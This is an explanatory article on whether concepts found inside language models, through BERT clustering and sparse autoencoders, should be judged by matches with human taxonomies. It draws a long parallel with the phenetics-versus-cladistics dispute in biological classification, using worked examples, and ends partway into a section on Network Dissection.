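# Should concepts found inside AI models be judged against human taxonomies?

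## How concepts are extracted from models and compared with human classifications

Latent concepts are groupings of inputs that researchers find in a neural network's internal activity without specifying in advance which groupings to look for. One might contain the names of the months, another adjectives ending in "-est", and another a set of words that no dictionary lists together. Finding them is part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers often compare a grouping with an existing human classification, such as the parts of speech, and treat a close match as a sign that the grouping is genuine. Whether a match is good evidence of this is disputed, and part of the dispute concerns how to find groupings and how to measure a match.

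### Vectors and clusters

A language model splits text into words or pieces of words and gives each one a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of layers, each of which recomputes every word's vector using the vectors of the words around it. So "bank" in a sentence about rivers gets a different vector from "bank" in a sentence about loans. The base version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that many studies of latent concepts examine, has twelve layers and uses 768 numbers per word.

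A vector of 768 numbers is a point in a space of 768 dimensions, and nearby points are words in context that the model represents in similar ways. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, hypothesised that clumps of nearby points are the concepts the model has learned. To find the clumps they sampled 250,000 sentences of news text, dropped function words such as "the" along with very rare and more frequent words, and kept about 210,000 word occurrences. They ran the sentences through BERT, recorded the vectors and clustered each layer separately with Ward's method, which works like this:

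1. Put every word occurrence in a cluster of its own.
2. For each pair of clusters, calculate how much the total spread within clusters would grow if the two became one. Spread is the sum of squared distances from each point to the centre of its cluster.
3. Merge the pair for which the growth is smallest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a chosen number of clusters, K, remains.

For clusters A and B with centres $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, the growth in spread is

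$$\frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\lVert \mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose three words lie on a line, with "robin" at 0, "wren" at 1 and "hammer" at 5. Merging "robin" with "wren" adds 0.5 to the spread, while merging "wren" with "hammer" would add 8, so the two birds merge first. Merging "hammer" into their cluster would then add 13.5.

The successive merges form a tree that shows which clusters are most closely related. In BERT's tree, for example, decimal numbers used as percentages are next to decimal numbers used for sums of money. Each point is an occurrence of a word, so one word can belong to several clusters. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) gives the example of "trump", whose different facets fall into different latent concepts.

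Researchers must decide when to stop merging clusters, which determines the number of clusters, K. Dalvi and colleagues tried two standard techniques for choosing K, got no reliable answer from either, and settled on 1,000 by judgement, aiming to avoid both a few huge clusters and many tiny ones. Other studies have used 600, and *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) used 400 for a baseline built on Ward's method. The merging method also needs the distance between every pair of points, which takes about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 vectors. *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* (Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani, 2023) therefore used K-means, which needs less memory. This algorithm starts with K centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, recomputes the centres and repeats until they stop moving. The choice of algorithm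 affects how many clusters match human categories. On the same 245,000 words, in a BERT model with extra training in part-of-speech tagging, 60.2% of the K-means clusters matched a part of speech, compared with 47.8% of the Ward clusters.

### Sparse autoencoders

Clustering puts each word occurrence in exactly one group, even though the same occurrence can be a bird name, a plural and the first word of its sentence. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) relaxes this restriction by rewriting each occurrence's vector as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. The SAE is a small network trained separately on the vectors of a finished model.

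Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, set out a common version. Given a vector $x$ from the language model, the SAE computes a longer vector $z$ and then tries to rebuild the original from it:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(x-b_{pre})+b_{enc})),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{dec}\,z+b_{dec}.$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimize the squared error $\lVert\hat{x}-x\rVert^2$. TopK sets all but the k largest entries of $z$ to zero, and ReLU sets any negative entries to zero. Instead of using TopK, an older version penalizes the size of $z$, which also pushes most entries to zero. Each position in $z$ is a feature, and the inputs that activate it are the members of a latent concept.

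Sparsity is used because a large body of text covers a vast number of concepts, while any one sentence covers only a few. Rebuilding each vector from a handful of features puts some pressure on each feature to represent one thing. An individual neuron in a language model, by contrast, tends to respond to many unrelated inputs. Peng and colleagues list an SAE feature labelled "Byzantine Empire" that is active on English, French and Spanish text about that empire.

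*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on the technique, emphasised that it needs only unlabelled activity from the model. Researchers name each feature afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, or by using the decoder to add it to the model's activity and watching what changes, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes. When there are many thousands of features, another language model usually names them. It receives texts with high and low values of a feature and describes what the high-value texts have in common.

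### How probing differs

Both methods reverse the order of probing, an older technique in which the researcher picks the concept first. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a model trained to judge whether a text is positive or negative. Using text in which every word is labeled with its part of speech, a researcher trains a second, usually simple, classifier to predict each word's label from the model's internal vectors. If the classifier does well, the vectors contain information about parts of speech.

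It is harder to say how well a probing classifier must perform, since a flexible one can memorise which word goes with which label. Belinkov reviews one remedy, a control task, in which researchers give the words random labels, train the same classifier on those, and subtract its score from the score on the real labels. No control can reveal a concept missing from the researcher's list. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, name this reliance on a fixed set of concepts as the main limit of probing.

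Peng and colleagues describe the concept as an input to a probing study and an output of an SAE study. They accept that SAEs have fallen short of simpler methods in large evaluations where the concept was known in advance. Across 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the model's vectors. But Peng and colleagues do not rule out using SAEs for known concepts, and they point to a growning number of positive results.

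### The yardsticks

A cluster is a list of words and an SAE feature is a column of numbers, and neither comes with a label. Dalvi and colleagues had annotators inspect and name a sample of BERT's clusters. Because this is slow, Alam, Dalvi and colleagues (2022), in *ConceptX*, built a tool that automatically labels clusters that match an existing linguistic classification. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) instead used a language model to help label the clusters, without matching them to an outside classification. Matching remains attractive because it gives a number, though that number depends on the human taxonomy that supplies the classes.

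Part-of-speech tags sort words by grammatical role, and the usual English set comes from the Penn Treebank. Marcus, Marcinkiewicz and Santorini (1993) built this corpus for research in language processing, speech recognition and theoretical linguistics. Their paper, *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English*, describes more than 4.5 million words of American English labeled by part of speech. The tags are finer than the categories in school grammar, with separate tags for past-tense verbs and comparative adjectives such as "taller". Dalvi and colleagues used 44 of these tags.

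*Towards Universal Semantic Tagging* (Abzianidze, 2017) proposed a more recent set of labels, semantic tags, because part-of-speech tags provide too little information for semantic parsing, which turns sentences into formal representations of their meaning. Semantic tags are meant to apply across languages. The months of the year, for example, have their own tag.

WordNet began at Princeton University in 1985, when a group of psychologists and linguists wanted a way to search a dictionary by meaning instead of alphabetically. *WordNet* (Miller, 1995) describes the result as sets of synonyms joined by semantic relations. Those relations, such as a robin being a kind of bird, make it an ontology rather than a plain list of tags. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) also sorts vocabulary by meaning. James Pennebaker, Martha Francis and Roger Booth developed it so that psychologists could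 score a text by counting its words about emotion, social life, work and other topics.

Models trained on other material need different classifications for comparison. Concepts from models of protein sequences can be compared with Swiss-Prot, a database that Amos Bairoch founded in Geneva in 1986. Its expert curators record what each protein does and which parts of its sequence are responsible. Concepts from models trained on medical records can be compared with diagnostic codes, chiefly the International Classification of Diseases. It grew out of a nineteenth-century list of causes of death, and the World Health Organization now maintains it for health statistics.

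The people who made these classifications did not have neural networks in mind, and their purposes shaped the classes. For example, hospitals and insurers also use diagnostic codes for billing, and the American version gives different codes to the initial treatment of a fracture and to follow-up care for the same fracture. This distinction matters to whoever pays for the care but has little to do with the injury.

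Applying a taxonomy at scale also involves machines. In the BERT study, Dalvi and colleagues trained BERT-based classifiers on human-labelled text, then used them to label the news text. The study therefore compared BERT's concepts with part-of-speech labels produced by a related model.

### Purity, coverage and F1

Papers in this area usually call the agreement between a latent concept and a human class "alignment", but "match" is the better term because "alignment" has another meaning in AI safety. Suppose a cluster contains 20 words, 19 of which are bird names, and the whole vocabulary contains 400 bird names. Purity, the share of the cluster's words that belong to the class, is 19/20, or 95%. Coverage, the share of the class's words that are in the cluster, is 19/400, or 4.75%.

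The BERT studies match clusters to human labels by purity, the share of a cluster that carries the same label. Dalvi and colleagues require at least 90%. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) requires 95%, as do Hawasly and colleagues. The bird cluster passes both tests, even though it leaves out 381 of the 400 bird words. Purity can't show whether the cluster is a sensible finer class, such as seabirds, or an arbitrary fragment.

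Purity also tends to be higher when clusters are small. Stanford NLP's textbook chapter *Evaluation of clustering* notes that purity is perfect when every item has its own cluster. Durrani and colleagues avoid this extreme case by considering only clusters with more than five different words.

F1 combines the two measures. It is their harmonic mean, which stays low unless both are high:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times \text{purity}\times \text{coverage}}{\text{purity}+\text{coverage}}$$

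For the bird cluster, this comes to about 0.09 out of 1, so the same 20 words clearly match by one standard and almost completely fail by another.

The fairer verdict depends on whether one expects a single latent concept to hold a whole human class. SAEs often split one human concept across several features. For that reason, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), which deals with images, uses a version of the F score that gives purity more weight, and looks for a small group of features that together reproduce a human label. Combining them can have a large effect on the score. If 21 clusters each held 19 different bird words and one stray, their union would have a purity of 95%, a coverage of 99.75% and an F1 of about 0.97.

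The literature uses terms inconsistently, which can mislead readers. Hawasly and colleagues use "coverage" for the share of human classes that at least one cluster matches, a property of the whole set of clusters. In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) print a matching formula that divides by the size of the human class, which would measure how much of that class a single cluster covers. With 1,000 clusters and classes as large as "noun", hardly any cluster could reach their 90% threshold under that formula, so they probably computed purity instead.

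### Three senses of "real"

When researchers call a latent concept real, they may mean that the model uses it in its computation, that it corresponds to a distinction in the world, or that people share it, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

Showing that a model uses a concept requires causal evidence. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot refusing a request. If the activity in some layer predicts refusals, then refusal is readable from that layer. To show that the activity affects refusals, a researcher has to change it and see whether the refusals change too. In controlled tests, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) recovered properties from a model's vectors with high accuracy even though the model's task did not require them, so being able to read a property does not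 show that the model uses it. A concept tracks the world if the things its words refer to have something in common that would be there even if no model or person had grouped them. A concept is shared if people already sort things that way, which is what a match with a human taxonomy measures most directly.

A cluster can match a concept people share without matching a real division in the world. One of BERT's clusters contains "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" together with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny", and Dalvi and colleagues labelled it feminine roles. People have long associated domestic work with women, but men also do these jobs. The cluster also includes a use of "housekeeping" from a headline about welfare staff who had uncovered an error in disability benefits, although nothing in it indicates anyone's sex. Clustering cannot show whether BERT uses the grouping when it makes predictions,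 and how much harm the stereotype could do depends on that.

Conversely, a model might rely on a grouping that tracks a real division for which people have no word. Such a grouping could well fall below the matching threshold for every class in any existing taxonomy, and it would then look the same as noise. So the question is whether a match with a human taxonomy is good evidence that a concept is real in more than the shared sense, or whether judging concepts by their matches hides what models have learned and people have not. Ward's method makes this problem harder because it groups words only by how close their vectors are, and we can't tell from closeness alone why the members of a group belong together. Biologists had already argued over this when the school known as phenetics proposed classifying organisms by overall similarity.

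## The dispute in biology over similarity and descent

Taxonomists agree on many groups, such as birds, but not on what makes them groups. Three schools argued about this from the late 1950s into the 1980s, and the dispute grew so bitter that historians write of the "systematics wars". Pheneticists grouped organisms by how many traits they shared. Cladists accepted only groups consisting of an ancestor and all its descendants. Evolutionary taxonomists, the established school at the time, considered both descent and how much a lineage had changed.

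### What makes a group real

Ernst Mayr and George Gaylord Simpson were the leading evolutionary taxonomists. They held that members of a real group shared a common ancestor and had not diverged too much since. A lineage that took up a new way of life and changed greatly could become its own group, which is why birds have their own class. Finding groups took judgement. Sterner (2014), in *Well-Structured Biology*, a history of numerical taxonomy, summarises the eight steps that Simpson set out in 1961, from selecting specimens to naming groups. The taxonomist infers an evolutionary pattern at the sixth step and turns it into a ranked classification at the seventh. Simpson expected a good deal of "overlapping, jumping, and backtracking" among the steps, and beginners mostly learned the craft from experienced taxonomists.

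Willi Hennig, a German entomologist, laid the foundations of cladistics in a 1950 book, which appeared in English in 1966. Cladists consider a group real only if it is a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants. They consider a group that leaves out some descendants artificial, however different those descendants look. Cladists find clades through shared derived traits, which first appeared in the group's ancestor and which its descendants inherited. They don't count older traits, so having a backbone is not evidence that cats are closer to dogs than to trout, since all three have one.

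Phenetics had several beginnings. Sterner counts three sets of researchers who published its founding papers between June 1957 and July 1958: A. J. Cain and G. A. Harrison at Oxford, the bacteriologist Peter Sneath in London, and Robert Sokal and Charles Michener at the University of Kansas. Sokal and Sneath then joined forces and in 1963 published *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy*, which became the school's manifesto. For pheneticists, members of a group resemble one another, over all their traits, more than they resemble outsiders. The procedure goes like this:

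1. Choose the specimens, which may be individuals, species or anything else.
2. Score each one on as many traits as practical, giving a table with a row for each specimen and a column for each trait.
3. Give every trait the same weight.
4. Calculate the similarity of every pair.
5. Cluster the specimens by similarity and draw the result as a tree.

Each step uses only what the previous step produced. Taxonomists who dislike the resulting tree may start again with other traits or another algorithm, but they may not revise the intermediate steps to change it. Sokal and Sneath considered this procedure much stricter than Simpson's backtracking, and it was also easy to program.

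Despite their quarrel, the older school and the pheneticists both treat degree of difference as important, while cladists treat it as unimportant, according to *Schools of Systematics*, a Kennesaw State University table comparing the three schools. This is why the older school and the pheneticists often agree on the final groups, as they do for the crocodile.

### A crocodile, a lizard and a bird

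The table below scores four animals on eight traits, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The salamander is there for comparison. Its lineage split off before the other three separated from one another, so its traits give some idea of what their common ancestor was like.

| Trait | Salamander | Lizard | Crocodile | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egg with an amnion (a membrane around the embryo) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
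| Heart with four chambers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gizzard | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Feathers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Toothless beak | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tail bones fused into a stump | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Warm blood | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A simple phenetic measure of similarity divides the number of traits on which two animals agree by the number compared. The lizard and crocodile agree on six of the eight traits, which gives 0.75. The crocodile and bird agree on three (0.375), and the lizard and bird on one (0.125). Average-linkage clustering merges the most similar pair first, so it joins the lizard and crocodile. It then adds the bird at a similarity of 0.25, the average of its similarities to those two.

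A cladist would first ask which agreements come from new traits. Of the six traits on which the lizard and crocodile agree, five are traits that both lack, as does the salamander. The sixth, the egg, is new relative to the salamander, but the bird has it too, so none of the six sets the lizard and crocodile apart as a pair. The crocodile and bird share two new traits that the lizard lacks, the four-chambered heart and the gizzard. The bird's five remaining traits are also new, but only the bird has them, so they are not evidence of which animals it is related to.

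Counting changes gives the same answer. If crocodile and bird are the closest pair, each trait needs to have arisen only once, for a total of eight changes. If crocodile and lizard are the closest pair, the heart and the gizzard must each have changed twice, for a total of ten. Preferring the tree with fewer changes is called parsimony. A single trait can still mislead, since mammals evolved a four-chambered heart separately. But fossils and DNA also support pairing crocodiles with birds. Crocodiles and birds are the surviving branches of the archosaurs, a group that included the dinosaurs.

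The traditional class of reptiles contains lizards, snakes, turtles and crocodiles but no birds, so it groups animals by similarity. Mayr knew that crocodiles share a more recent ancestor with birds than with lizards, but kept them among the reptiles because birds had diverged so far. A cladist, who classifies by descent alone, must either count birds as reptiles or give up the class.

Similarity and descent disagree here because the lineages changed by different amounts. Let $s$ be the number of changes in the lineage that crocodile and bird shared after the lizard's lineage split off. Let $l$ be the changes in the lizard's lineage since that split, and $c$ and $b$ the changes in the crocodile's and the bird's since they parted. If no change happened twice or went into reverse, the numbers of traits on which the animals differ are

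$$d(\text{lizard, crocodile})=l+s+c,\qquad d(\text{crocodile, bird})=c+b .$$

The crocodile is more similar to the bird than to the lizard only if $b<l+s$. In the table, $b$ is 5, $l$ is 0 and $s$ is 2, so the crocodile is more similar to the lizard. The bird's lineage changed so much that similarity no longer reflects how closely the bird and the crocodile are related.

### The case for phenetics

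Sneath came to taxonomy from medicine. He had sorted 38 strains of *Chromobacterium*, a genus of soil and water bacteria that occasionally infects people, into two broad groups, but didn't know whether they were two species. Sneath (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled reading the theory of taxonomy and finding very little logic in how people made classifications. Specialists stressed some traits over others without saying why. They also proposed histories of descent, despite having hardly any fossil evidence for bacteria.

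Sneath realised on a London bus that taxonomists didn't need to give extra weight to traits that seem important. A trait looks important because other traits go along with it. Feathers seem a better guide than colour because an animal with feathers nearly always has wings, a beak and warm blood too. But if the taxonomist scores those other traits as well, they will group the birds together without any extra weight for feathers, and adding weight would count the same evidence twice.

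Equal weights and a fixed procedure also make the work repeatable. Two people who apply the same algorithm to the same table get the same tree, and someone without years of training on bees or bacteria can check it. This mattered to the founders, most of whom were outsiders to taxonomy and had to take specialists' classifications on trust.

Pheneticists also objected that reasoning from descent was circular. Taxonomists inferred much of evolutionary history from classifications of living species, then used that history to justify the classifications. Cain, who worked on land snails with few useful fossils, knew how little independent evidence of descent there could be. Hennig answered that a hypothesis about a whole family tree and the evidence from single traits could each be used to correct the other, repeatedly, which he called reciprocal illumination. This would be circular in a formal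 proof, but much empirical work proceeds this way. His reply holds if some of the evidence could require a change in the tree, and DNA has since supplied much evidence of this kind.

The pheneticists' most ambitious claim was that phenetic groups are the most useful ones for science in general. The idea came from the botanist J. S. L. Gilmour, who argued in 1940 that a natural classification draws on all the attributes of its members and so serves a wide range of purposes, while an artificial one uses few attributes and serves few purposes. Sorting plants by flower colour helps someone plan a garden but is of little other use, whereas knowing that a plant is a grass tells them about its stems, leaves, flowers and pollen. Sokal and Sneath adopted this view and held that a system is more natural the more statements one can make about its classes. Their definition doesn't refer to evolution,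 so it could also apply to rocks or words.

Cladists can answer that descent is the reason traits go together, so clades should support predictions about traits that nobody has observed. Crocodiles and birds both have four-chambered hearts, and palaeontologists infer that dinosaurs, which descend from the same ancestor, had them too. The traditional class of reptiles doesn't support this inference, but it is more useful for other questions. A zookeeper estimating how much a crocodile will eat should think of it as a large cold-blooded reptile, since a warm-blooded bird of the same weight would need far more food. Neither way of grouping is best for every purpose, which is a problem for Gilmour's idea if it means that one classification should be.

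### Which traits, and how much weight

The trait table shows how much the phenetic result depends on choices made before the calculation. Five of the eight traits belong only to the bird. A taxonomist who considered all five part of one adaptation for flight could enter them as a single trait. Lizard and crocodile would then agree on two traits out of four, and crocodile and bird on three out of four, making the crocodile more similar to the bird than to the lizard. Keeping the five separate but giving each a weight below 0.4, with the other traits at 1, has the same effect. Weighting all traits equally therefore still involves a choice about weights, because a taxonomist who splits one feature into five traits counts it five times.

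The result also depends on the formula used to measure similarity. Sneath's early work on bacteria left out traits that both organisms lacked, for the good reason that two things can have endless absences in common. Without shared absences, the lizard and crocodile share one of the three traits that either has, or 0.33. The crocodile and bird share three of eight, or 0.375, and narrowly become the closest pair. Cormack's *A Review of Classification* (1971), which surveyed methods for the Royal Statistical Society, found a great many definitions of both similarity and cluster. Cormack complained that people increasingly summarised data by clusters, "often irrelevantly and unjustifiably".

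Sokal and Sneath had a serious reply, which was to use many more traits. They treated the traits in a study as a sample from the much larger number that an organism's genes produce, and the share of matches as an estimate of the share in the whole population. They supported this with two hypotheses about genes. One was that most traits depend on several genes and most genes affect several traits. The other was that no large class of genes affects only one kind of trait or one region of the body. If both hold, no trait is special, and almost any large selection should give about the same answer. For a random sample of $n$ independent traits and a true similarity of $S$, the standard error is

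$$\sqrt{\frac{S(1-S)}{n}} .$$

With $S$ at 0.75 this is about 0.15 for eight traits and 0.04 for 122.

Researchers don't draw traits at random from a list. Sokal and Sneath defined a unit trait as one that a researcher could not logically subdivide within a given study, but a better microscope can reveal new subdivisions, and the specialist still decides where to look. Sterner judges that their argument from genes proved insufficient and that nothing has clearly replaced it, although later schools kept treating traits as a sample. A stable answer can also be wrong about descent. If one lineage has changed far more than the others, using a thousand well-chosen traits instead of eight will make the wrong pairing look more certain.

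Even so, similarity scores can hold more information about descent than clustering gets out of them. Suppose that one keeps the salamander in the calculation and counts the traits on which each pair differs. There are three ways to divide four animals into two pairs, and for each of them one can add up the differences within the pairs:

- Salamander with lizard, and crocodile with bird: 1 + 5 = 6.
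- Salamander with crocodile, and lizard with bird: 3 + 7 = 10.
- Salamander with bird, and lizard with crocodile: 8 + 2 = 10.

The division with the smallest total matches the family tree, even though it comes from the same table that gave the wrong groups under average linkage. Average linkage recovers descent reliably only when lineages change at similar rates. Comparing the sums does not require similar rates, but it does require that changes rarely repeat or reverse. Biologists later built distance methods on this principle and still use them to estimate family trees. The first calculation went wrong because its rule for turning similarities into groups assumed something about how the similarities arose.

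### Can a classification do without theory?

Mayr attacked the pheneticists on this point and said that theory should guide classification. David Hull, a philosopher of biology, examined all three schools in *Contemporary Systematic Philosophies* (1970) and also concluded that classification could not be free of theory. To fill in one column of a trait table, a taxonomist must decide whether a structure in one animal is the same as a structure in another. A bat's wing and a human arm look different and do different things, so entering them under one heading takes some knowledge of anatomy and development. Hull also doubted that there was a single quantity of overall similarity for pheneticists to measure. He found it unclear, too, how evolutionary taxonomists got from a history of descent to one particular classification.

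The philosophical essay *Two kinds of natural classification, and hybrid classifications* (2010) makes a related objection to Mayr. The branching order of a family tree is a fact about the past, whereas how different two animals seem depends partly on what observers notice. A class such as the reptiles mixes the two, so a reader can't tell which one a given boundary reflects. This is a strong argument against using divergence that a taxonomist judges by eye, but a weaker one against using measured divergence, because the amount of change in a lineage is also a fact about the past.

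In the late 1970s a group of cladists came to accept part of the pheneticists' view. These pattern cladists, among them Gareth Nelson, Norman Platnick and Colin Patterson, held that biologists could find nested groups without assuming evolution. In the table, the lizard, crocodile and bird all have an amniotic egg. Of these, only the crocodile and bird have a four-chambered heart, and only the bird has feathers. Common descent explains this nesting, but on their view a biologist can see it before explaining it.

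Pattern cladists thus wanted to keep evolutionary theory out of classification, as Sokal and Sneath did, but they rejected overall similarity. Their method works on the table because it ignores absences. Snakes are a harder case because their ancestors had legs and lost them, which makes the absence of legs a new trait. A pattern cladist can reply that a snake's other traits place it firmly among four-legged animals, so the missing legs must be a modification. This is a good reply, but it depends on expecting traits to form nested groups, and common descent is the main reason to expect that of organisms.

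### Agreement with older classifications

Sokal entered taxonomy through a test that compared a statistical classification with a human one. Over lunch in the entomology department at Kansas, he claimed that statistics could classify insects more reliably than specialists could, and in Sterner's account he bet on it. Michener, the department's authority on bees, accepted the challenge and supplied scores for 122 traits in 98 species of solitary bee, a group he had already classified by traditional means. Sokal then had to invent a method and apply it. According to the National Academy of Sciences (2024) memoir of Sokal, which a former student co-wrote, this took a lot of calculation on tabulating machines and mechanical calculators.

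Sterner reports that the result slightly improved on Michener's own classification, and Michener accepted it. In 1957 the two concluded that the method "can be used to remove some of the subjective bias from taxonomy". They took a couple of years to realise that they had measured only similarity and left out evolutionary history.

In this study, the new groups' agreement with Michener's classification made the method credible, and any differences could count as corrections to his classification. This is reasonable in principle, just as there is some reason to trust a thermometer at other temperatures if it agrees with a trusted one at most. But Michener had supplied the trait scores and helped to evaluate the results, so the agreement was less independent than it looks. With no outside record of the bees' history, his judgement was also the main way to tell an improvement from a mistake.

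Michener himself never thought quantitative methods were enough. West-Eberhard and Engel (2017), in *Charles D. Michener*, quote his warning that such methods "must not be allowed to separate the systematist from the organisms themselves". He thought that interpreting data about bees required knowing how they behave and what their structures do.

To make up for the lack of an outside record, Joseph Camin, another Kansas professor, drew the Caminalcules, a set of imaginary animals with an invented ancestry. Researchers could compare the ancestry a method recovered with the one Camin had invented, although an invented history may be tidier than a real one.

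The Kansas work also produced methods that are now standard in statistics. West-Eberhard and Engel trace average-linkage clustering, also called the unweighted pair group method with arithmetic mean, to a 1958 paper by Sokal and Michener. In 1962 Sokal and F. James Rohlf introduced the cophenetic correlation, which measures how closely a tree reproduces the similarities it was built from. It is the correlation between the original similarity of each pair of items and the level at which the tree first joins them. In the crocodile example the original values are 0.75, 0.375 and 0.125, and the tree's are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25. The correlation is 0.92, which shows that a tree can fit its data closely and still be wrong about descent.

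Taxonomists continued to compare their results with accepted groups. Tadauchi (1982), in *A Numerical Taxonomic Study of the Genus Andrena (Hymenoptera, Andrenidae) of Japan*, scored 85 kinds of bee on 130 traits and tried five clustering methods. Trees built from distances agreed better than trees built from correlations with both the original data and the conventional classification. But if conventional taxonomists had grouped the bees largely by appearance, both comparisons mainly tested how well the trees summarised appearance, and neither could reveal a case like the crocodile's.

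Agreement across a change of theory is more striking. Hull quotes the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's remark that the groups of the Linnaean tradition largely survived Darwin, though naturalists who believed in separate creation had drawn them. The most likely explanation is that close relatives usually look alike, so people who sorted by appearance were also sorting by descent without knowing it. The exceptions tend to be lineages that changed at very unequal rates. Cladists accept Linnaeus's class of birds as a clade, but he also put the crocodile in the genus *Lacerta*, with the lizards.

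Evolutionary taxonomists valued this continuity because biologists need stable names, and they treated an established group as a reasonable starting point. Strict cladists gave no weight to a group's age. They rejected any group that left out some of an ancestor's descendants, even when everyone knew what its name meant.

### What was settled

Most zoologists and botanists now accept Hennig's rule that formal groups should be clades, and phenetics did not prevail as an account of what animal classification is for. West-Eberhard and Engel note that other quantitative methods have replaced it in the study of descent, while its offshoots remain useful in ecology and the study of behaviour. According to Sterner, microbiologists received phenetics warmly, botanists were moderately receptive, and zoologists showed little interest. Bacteria pass genes between lineages, so no single tree captures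 their whole history, and microbiologists still use overall similarity between genomes to help distinguish species.

The two camps also shared ideas and methods. In 1965, Sokal and Camin published an early numerical method for estimating family trees by parsimony, and the National Academy of Sciences memoir calls it the first. James Farris, who became a prominent cladist, at first shared the numerical taxonomists' belief in using large numbers of traits and mathematical analysis. Cladists still started with a table of traits and ended with a branching diagram, but they changed the method for getting from one to the other.

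New data did much to settle questions of fact. According to the memoir, all the methods of the 1970s suffered from relying on bodily traits that researchers had mostly defined arbitrarily, and the field would probably have developed very differently with plentiful DNA. Biologists no longer seriously doubt that crocodiles are closer to birds by descent. But DNA can't settle whether a classification should record only descent. Biologists who write "reptile" or "fish" in the everyday sense are using a group that suits a purpose other than recording descent, not making a mistake about ancestry.

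### From organisms to latent concepts

Sokal and Sneath thought their methods "equally applicable to concepts and entities other than organisms", and the clustering of BERT's vectors is close to what they had in mind, with word occurrences in place of specimens and the 768 coordinates in place of traits. Ward's method originated separately, in work Joe Ward published in 1963 while classifying personnel for the US Air Force, but, like average linkage, it builds a tree by successive merging.

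Suppose a researcher clusters the lizard, the crocodile and the bird by similarity and compares the clusters with the traditional classes. The cluster of lizard and crocodile has a purity of 100% for reptiles and includes every reptile in the table. A cluster of crocodile and bird, which form a clade, would have a purity of only 50% for either class. That is far below the 90% threshold that Dalvi and colleagues used, so the clade would count as an unmatched concept. In this case matching favors the group that does not reflect descent, because the people who made the classes and the algorithm that made the clusters both went by similarity.

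The problem of weights also applies to language models. Michener chose which traits of bees to compare, whereas a language model's coordinates come from training it to predict text. That training also determines which distinctions produce large differences between vectors. This removes one source of human bias from the traits, but it does not make the clustering neutral. Squared distance gives most influence to the coordinates that vary most, and rescaling them can change the clusters, much as merging five traits of the bird into one changed the crocodile's nearest neighbour.

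The analogy does not extend to descent. The occurrences of "robin" and "wren" in a corpus did not inherit their vectors from a common ancestor. They have no older and newer traits to tell apart, and no equivalent of the salamander to show which is which, so a cladist's best tools cannot be applied. Without branching descent, there is also little reason to expect words to form a single tree, but a tree-building clustering algorithm will return one anyway.

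However, groups can have an organising principle without having a common ancestor. The essay on hybrid classifications gives the example of minerals, which a geologist may identify by their chemical composition and structure or by the process that produced them. Pyrite looks enough like gold to fool people, but it is iron sulphide and behaves differently when heated. Descent is also only one kind of shared cause. A reader of the essay replied that sharks, tuna and dolphins have similar shapes because they all live as large aquatic predators, and that biologists set this cause aside because they want the tree of descent. An ecologist might reasonably group the animals by it instead. For latent concepts, the nearest substitute for descent may be the role a grouping plays in the model's computation.

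## The case for human taxonomies as the standard

Sokal's classification of bees gained credibility because it largely agreed with groups that Michener had defined by other methods. Researchers who compare latent concepts with human taxonomies reason in much the same way. Their argument requires only that an established classification, even an imperfect one, provides things a list of clusters doesn't, including a check from outside the model.

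### Agreement between independent sources

The cluster described earlier has 19 bird names among its 20 words. If a vocabulary of 20,000 words has 400 bird names, 20 words drawn at random would include 0.4 of them on average, so the cluster did not arise by chance. The algorithm did not have the list of bird names, and the people who compiled it had never seen the model, so something must have led both to a similar grouping. This evidence depends on comparing the cluster with the list, because people who only read through clusters can find a theme in almost any set of words, and a list of birds alone is not evidence about the model.

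Bayes' rule shows how much a match is worth. Let $R$ mean that a latent concept is real in some chosen sense, and $M$ that it matches a human class. Then

$$\frac{P(R\mid M)}{P(\text{not }R\mid M)}=\frac{P(M\mid R)}{P(M\mid \text{not }R)}\times\frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not }R)} .$$

A match with a human taxonomy is strong evidence that a concept is real if matches would be much rarer among concepts that are not real. Fixing the taxonomy in advance helps keep such false matches rare. A researcher who made up the classes after reading the clusters could match almost anything, so a match would be about as likely for concepts that are not real as for real ones.

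Language models are only partly independent of human taxonomies because they learn from text by people who already use those categories. A model may group birds together because people write about them together. Such a match is still good evidence that the model has learned the category, but it is not an independent discovery that birds form a group.

### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated this kind of check for convolutional networks, then the standard design for recognising images. Each unit in such a network produces a coarse map of how strongly it responds to each part of an image. The paper tested whether a unit's strongest responses fall on things that people have a word for.

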